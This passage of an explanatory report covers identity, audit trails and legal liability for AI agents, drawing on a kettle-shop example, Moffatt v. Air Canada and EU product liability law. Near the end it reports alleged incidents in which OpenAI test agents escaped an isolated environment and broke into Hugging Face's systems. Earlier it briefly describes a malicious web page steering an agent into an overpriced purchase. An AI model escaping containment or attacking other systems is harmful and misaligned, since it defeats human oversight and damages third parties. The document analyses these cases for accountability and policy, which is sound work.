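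An expiry time gives limited protection against fast software. If a thief obtained a token that allowed unlimited £50 purchases for another hour and used it once a minute, the losses would reach £3,000. A token that allowed only one such purchase would limit the loss to £50, however late it was cancelled.

An instruction can also change meaning when it reaches another organisation. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent first reply with a structured interpretation of the instruction. An accounting agent might reply that it understands the request as one for read-only access to the amounts and supplier names in the 2025 transactions. The user or the sending agent would approve this interpretation, and both the reply and the approval would go into the log.

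When many agents are involved, there may be no single record that shows which one caused a mistake. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) calls this attribution dilution and proposes a trace tree, which records each action beneath the one that led to it so that an investigator can work backwards. Besanson tested the wider SARC system on a simulated purchasing task, where it prevented every breach of a strict rule as long as the checks were exact. The reported results measure how well the system enforces rules, but they don't show whether investigators could reconstruct a failure across real companies.

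Shared agents are a further difficulty because teammates who use one agent in a group chat may have different permissions. South found no widely used protocol for this case.

### What a valid credential doesn't show

Official guidance on agents increasingly calls for traceable identity, meaning that every agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify. Its credentials should cover specific actions, expire after a set time, and not work for any other agent. This lets others check which agent they are dealing with, determine afterwards which one acted, and stop one that causes harm.

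The principle also requires renewed attestation, a fresh confirmation of what the agent is, when the underlying model changes. The model's developer should announce significant changes, such as further training, and the deployer should then renew the agent's credentials. If Robin, the shop's refund agent, switched to a newer model, the certificate it earned on the old one would need renewing.

A dishonest operator could skip this step and secretly swap the model behind a valid identifier, as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026). Common infrastructure credentials would not reveal the swap, because they identify the computer or software container that is running, not the model weights.

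Ramil and colleagues propose combining the identifier and the owner's delegation with a fingerprint of the model and a record of its behaviour. The fingerprint would detect different weights but not a rewritten system prompt, and the shop couldn't calculate one itself for a model it rents.

Checking behaviour is difficult because an agent's results vary even when it has not been replaced. Suppose Robin normally gets 95 per cent of test cases right and an inferior replacement would get 90 per cent. The shop runs 100 cases a day and investigates if 90 or fewer are correct. It would miss the replacement on about 45 per cent of days. It would almost certainly catch the replacement within a week, but it would also investigate the genuine Robin about once a month.

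Even an unchanged agent can misuse a valid permission. A malicious web page might cause Pip to pay £49.99 for a kettle worth £15. Every signature would be correct and the purchase would be within the limit, so the credential would not prevent the purchase, though the log would help the customer find out what happened.

### Who keeps the records

The records that make agents traceable can also expose their owners. In the scheme based on OpenID Connect, the identity provider takes part whenever Pip signs in, so it could learn which clinic, pharmacy and bank the customer uses. South and colleagues warn that this would allow extensive profiling. Chan and colleagues add that weaker anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers.

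Identity providers can reduce the risk by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same customer. Cryptographic methods could also let Pip prove that it has permission to spend £50 without revealing whom it is acting for. Both make the system more complicated, and an investigator would still need a lawful way to connect the pseudonym to a person.

A central registry can check applicants and cancel a stolen identity for everyone at once. But it is an attractive target for attackers, and every organisation that uses it has to trust whoever runs it. Ramil and colleagues argue that central registration suits agents poorly because operators can copy and retire them within moments, across platforms that don't trust one another. Their argument is more convincing for agents that work between companies than for agents inside one company, where existing software already issues short-lived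 identities automatically.

Ramil and colleagues prefer decentralised identifiers, which an operator creates from a cryptographic key without a registrar. Such an identifier proves that the signer of a message holds the key, but not who the signer is. Operators can also create them in bulk at almost no cost. Because registration is cheap, the open blockchain registry discussed earlier has already filled with placeholders.

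A conventional registration system can have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, let any program register and receive credentials. South objects that this produced large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or company. Checking who is behind each registration therefore matters more for accountability than whether the registry is central or decentralised.

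South and colleagues expect that combining signed credentials with ordinary OpenID tokens will be the most practical approach. An organisation that has checked an agent could sign a credential about it, which the agent would carry inside its token. Services could then keep using well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens.

### What is in use and what is only proposed

| Scheme | What it does | Status |
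|---|---|---|
| OAuth and OpenID Connect | Sign users in and give apps limited permissions | In wide use |
| MCP with OAuth | Connects agents to tools and data | In use, but in October 2025 it had no standard way for a tool's server to sign in to the service behind it |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID and similar products | Give a company's agents their own managed identities | Companies began introducing them by 2025, with limited compatibility |
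| Web Bot Auth | Signs an agent's web requests | Early use of a draft standard |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Records what a buyer asked for and approved | Published by Google in 2025 |
| Agent entries in company directories | Let staff add and remove agents much as they do employees | Draft |
| Delegation with three linked tokens | Shows a service both the user and the agent | Research proposal based on protocols in use |
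| SARC trace trees and model fingerprints | Trace chains of agents and detect changed models | Research proposals |

Web Bot Auth shows which company's agent platform sent a request, but not which customer authorised a purchase. AP2 is closer to what the kettle shop needs, because the customer signs one record of her instruction and another approving the particular kettle. If she has authorised the purchase in advance, Pip can generate the second record itself, but only for a kettle that meets her conditions exactly.

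Companies continue to release their own agent identity products. In *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, Jadhav (2026) reports that Nvidia's new platform combines software controls with optional hardware monitoring. South warns that separate systems like this could force an agent to hold dozens of identities.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing common guidance. In February 2026 it released a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking for comments on how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions, and prevent anyone from later denying those actions. According to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper received more than 600 formal responses and a demonstration project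 is planned.

NIST staff have since discussed the subject in two blog posts, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. In mid-November, the project was still inviting comments to help settle its scope and had yet to publish a draft project description, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, but these cover online services generally.

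In August, the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government, too, did not yet have a unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

The kettle shop can trace its own refunds without waiting for a standard. It could give each instance of Robin a short-lived credential, instead of having them all share one payment key, and record that credential with every payment, along with the model version and the manager who authorised Robin to make refunds.

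## Who answers for what an agent did?

The company that deploys an agent is usually responsible to the people the agent deals with, because the agent is not a legal person. The model's developer may also have to pay compensation if the agent is a defective product that injures someone or damages their belongings. Both rules are harder to apply when an agent behaves differently from run to run and several companies supplied its parts. A log of the instance and the person who authorised it can be used to identify whom to ask about an action, but it isn't enough to determine who should pay for any harm.

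### Causing harm, being liable and being able to explain

Suppose Robin, the shop's refund agent, wrongly refuses a customer a £40 refund. The developer's model generated the refusal. Another company's harness had dropped the 60-day rule from the context, the shop had never tested long sessions, and the customer had described the fault vaguely. All four parties may have helped cause the refusal.

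A person or company can be legally liable to compensate her without having made a mistake, as when an employer pays for an employee's error. Whoever is liable may also be unable to explain the refusal. The shop may pay her without ever learning why Robin refused, and the harness maker may owe her nothing even if it finds the fault in its code.

Variation between runs makes causation hard to prove. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without a party's mistake. Suppose Robin wrongly refuses 2 per cent of valid claims when the harness works and 6 per cent when it drops the rule. If the fault only adds refusals, the chance that it made the difference in any one wrongful refusal is

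(6 − 2)/6 = 67%

A civil claimant usually has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Every customer wrongly refused while the fault was present could therefore prove that the harness caused the refusal, including the third whom Robin would have refused anyway. If the normal rate of wrongful refusals were 4 per cent, the chance that the harness caused any one refusal would be 33 per cent, and none of the customers could prove it.

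A failure is also harder to explain when a replay may not repeat it. If Robin makes a particular mistake on one run in 100, an investigator who replays the case 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that responsibility is hard to assign because nobody controls every step, agents act faster than people can intervene, and legal rules are written for a sequence of human decisions. They say the word "autonomous" adds to the problem. Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that blames a deleted database on "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who set the agent's permissions, trained the model and approved its use. This is a good reason to question those people,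 but it doesn't show how to divide responsibility among them.

### The deployer answers as for its own acts

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with that policy.

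Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

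The main argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it chooses the agent, profits from it, sets its limits and can test it. The customer also knows whom to approach, and doesn't have to find out whether the model, the harness or the system prompt failed.

Sookman (2024) describes the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is weak authority for harder cases because Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and didn't supply the contract terms it relied on. A better-prepared company might defend itself more successfully.

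The claim also depended on negligence, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A shop that had tested Robin on thousands of cases, and still checked a sample every week, could argue that it had taken reasonable care even if one answer in a thousand was wrong. A customer harmed by a rare, random error could then lose a negligence claim, but might still succeed if Robin's promise had become part of a contract.

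The chatbot only gave information. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, is a closer comparison for agents that act. It can bind a business to a deal its representative had no permission to make, if the business gave customers reason to think the representative had permission. A similar rule for software would bind the shop if Robin promised a £150 refund, because the customer has no way of knowing about the £100 limit.

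In *Governing AI Agents* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that agency law and economics identify the right problems. An agent may have information its principal lacks, use its discretion badly, or pass work to others. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that operates at great speed and scale and makes decisions people can't easily interpret. Robin has no job to lose, unlike a clerk, so Kolt's argument is a reason to put the incentives on the people and companies behind the agent.

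The main objection to holding the deployer responsible is that it may control very little. The shop can't inspect the model it rents or correct a flaw in its training. It could try to recover its losses from the developer, but a small business has little power to negotiate a contract that allows this.

### The developer answers for a defective product

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software. It applies to products first supplied or used commercially after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to bring it into national law. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, list AI systems and software used over the internet among the products covered in the pre-publication text, *Directive of the European Parliament and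 of the Council* (2024). ActuIA points out in *Agents IA* (2026) that a company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer.

The case for this approach is that a developer, unlike a victim, can correct a flaw once for every customer and include the cost of accidents in its price. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compares harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

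The directive covers fewer harms than this comparison suggests.

| Harm caused by a defective agent | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent overheats a cooker, which burns its owner | Yes | Personal injury |
| A personal agent erases family photographs that have no backup | Yes | Destruction of private data |
| A coding agent erases a company's customer database | No | The data are for professional use |
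| A personal agent spends €300 on the wrong television | No | The loss is purely financial |
| A shop's agent refuses refunds to one ethnic group | No | Discrimination alone is not covered |

Other laws may still provide compensation in the last three cases. But most of the failures described so far, including Robin's £40 refusal and the two deleted company databases, fall outside the directive.

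Where it does apply, it eases some of the problems of proof. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. These rules would help someone whose agent erased her photographs once and then worked perfectly in every test.

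Under the directive, the manufacturer of a whole product and the manufacturer of a defective component can each be liable for the full amount. Neither can reduce its liability because a third party also contributed to the damage, or exclude it by contract, though the victim may receive less if she was partly at fault. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a shop that built an agent around a rented model could be the manufacturer of the whole product, with the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component.

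Updates again raise the question of when an agent remains the same agent. A manufacturer that still controls its software can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect. Claims normally expire ten years after the product first reached the market, but a substantial modification restarts the period. The 1985 rules still apply to products first supplied before 9 December 2026. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a personal agent launched in September 2026 becomes a new product when its maker replaces the model.

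The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a defect in an agent that nobody expects to be perfect. The test under the directive is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the directive sets no acceptable error rate. An agent that erases a folder on one run in 100,000 might be defective or just imperfect. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence.

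Lawmakers disagree about whether Europe needs more than this. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In an October 2026 debate, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was already a full rulebook. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

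American plaintiffs are testing similar arguments in court. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026, with claims that include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Both cases concern chatbots, and neither establishes how courts will treat an agent that makes a bad payment.

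### Each party answers for what it controlled

Another approach is to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented. The developer would answer for the model's behaviour, the harness maker for a rule the harness dropped, the deployer for excessive permissions and the user for misleading instructions. Each would then have a reason to fix its own part. Chan and colleagues give the example of an employee who uses an agent at work, where the company and the manager who reviews the agent's actions might also bear some responsibility.

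Courts have begun to consider whether suppliers, as well as deployers, can be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning the company and not its software. The ruling did not decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

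This approach may lead courts and employers to overestimate how much control the nearest person had. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where operators and pilots dealing with confusing automation received much of the blame.

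A clerk who approves hundreds of Robin's refunds a day could be in the same position. The clerk's name is on each approval, but people who review many routine requests often miss a bad one. Users can also be blamed. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. A customer chooses whether to share her password, but she can't control whether the agent misreads a payment page. To judge her control fairly, we would need to know what information, time and power she had to stop the mistake.

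Dividing liability can also delay the victim's compensation while the companies argue over their shares. Suppose a court divides a £10,000 loss into shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the company with the smallest share is bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the victim receives £8,000. If each is liable for the whole, as under the EU directive, she can recover the full £10,000 from either of the other two, and they bear the shortfall. Making each company liable for the whole still gives it a reason to fix its own part, and the victim doesn't have to work out which part failed.

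### The agent gets legal standing

Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities, but that some scholars want sufficiently capable future agents to have legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein address the risk of conflict with powerful future systems, not everyday disputes such as refunds. They argue that an AI system able to own property and make contracts would have more to gain from cooperating with people than from fighting them.

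The argument from accountability is based on an analogy between agents and companies. A company can own property, and people can sue it without working out which employee made the mistake. Similarly, an agent could hold a fund or an insurance policy that pays the people the agent harms, regardless of who supplied the faulty part.

The main objection to giving an agent legal standing is that it could shield the people who control the agent from liability. If the shop put £1,000 into Robin's fund and Robin caused £50,000 of harm, the victims would lose £49,000 unless they could also claim from the shop. A court would also have to decide whether the legal standing belonged to Robin's model, a running instance or the persona. Requiring the deployer to buy insurance would also provide money for victims, without raising that question. For today's commercial agents, legal standing would therefore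 give victims little that insurance couldn't provide more simply.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

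OpenAI both developed the models and ran the tests, so a court does not have to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer. The main dispute is whether OpenAI took adequate precautions. The state alleges that the company knew its models behaved unpredictably, deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

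The state concludes that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and uses the models' unpredictability as evidence against their developer, OpenAI. OpenAI could have foreseen that some of its agents might attack other systems, even though it could not have predicted each action they would take. The same reasoning would apply to the shop on a smaller scale, since a deployer that knows its agent's decisions vary can't treat every bad one as a surprise.

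The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

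Incident-reporting laws are meant to give governments information before a dispute reaches this stage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours from 1 January 2027. Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send a warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

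These duties concern serious dangers and security failures, so a shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds would not normally have to report it. A report to a government agency also doesn't necessarily give the victim an explanation.

### Two identical benefit claims

Public bodies also have duties of equal treatment and of giving reasons. They must decide similar cases the same way unless there is a relevant difference, and explain a decision well enough for the person affected to understand it and for a court to review it. The details vary by country and type of decision. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, obliges the EU's own administration to give reasons.

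Suppose Amira and Ben apply for housing support on the same day. They have the same income, the same number of children and identical flats in one building, each rented for £900. The agency's rules allow support for a "reasonable" rent. Its agent grants Amira's claim and refuses Ben's. The reason given in Ben's letter is that his rent is too high for the area.

If the agent grants claims like theirs with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that two identical claimants get different answers is

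2*p*(1 − *p*)

At 90 per cent, this is 18 per cent. Even at 99 per cent, about one pair in 50 would get different answers.

Ben appeals. The tribunal could examine several kinds of evidence, if the agency has kept them.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's claim and the rules | Whether he qualifies | Why the agent refused him |
| The letter to Ben | Whether the stated reason is relevant and fits the facts | Whether that reason produced the decision |
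| The saved context and tool results | Whether the agent had the right facts and rules | Why that context led to a refusal |
| Repeated runs of the same configuration | How often the agent refuses an identical claim | What tipped the original run |
| Decisions on similar claims | Whether people in Ben's position did better | Whether those decisions were correct |

If the tribunal can decide the claim afresh, it can look at the rent and the rules and ignore the agent. Ben may get his money, but people with the same claim who didn't appeal will get nothing.

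A court that reviews only whether the decision was lawful relies more on the reasons given for it. Suppose the agency runs Ben's claim 100 times, and the agent describes the rent as reasonable 90 times and as too high 10 times. The sentence in Ben's letter may look adequate on its own, but it can't explain why Amira succeeded, because her rent was the same. The only difference left is random variation between runs, which is not a relevant reason to treat two claimants differently.

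Human officials also disagree about similar cases, but their inconsistency is harder to show on appeal because no one can have an official decide the same claim 100 times with no memory of the earlier attempts. The agency can run that test on an agent if it still has access to the same model version. It may lose that access if the provider retires the model before the appeal.

Equal treatment would not always help Ben. If the rules set a maximum rent of £850, neither claimant would qualify and Amira's grant would be the mistake. Courts are generally unwilling to order a public body to repeat an unlawful payment. The comparison with Amira helps Ben most when the rules leave room for judgement, because the agency then has to justify deciding the two cases differently.

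Ben would also have to know about Amira, and claimants rarely see one another's files. The agency could find such cases more easily by resubmitting old claims and comparing the results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets more organisations that provide or deploy AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its recitals mention tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. But a test for bias between groups would miss Ben's problem if the agent refused claims at random across all groups.

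The agency could catch most of these refusals before sending them. If it ran each refused claim four more times, at least one run would almost certainly grant a claim like Ben's. Claims with conflicting results would go to an official, who would decide what counts as a reasonable rent and write the reasons. The official would need enough time to consider each case and the authority to overrule the agent. The extra runs would not catch wrongly granted claims.
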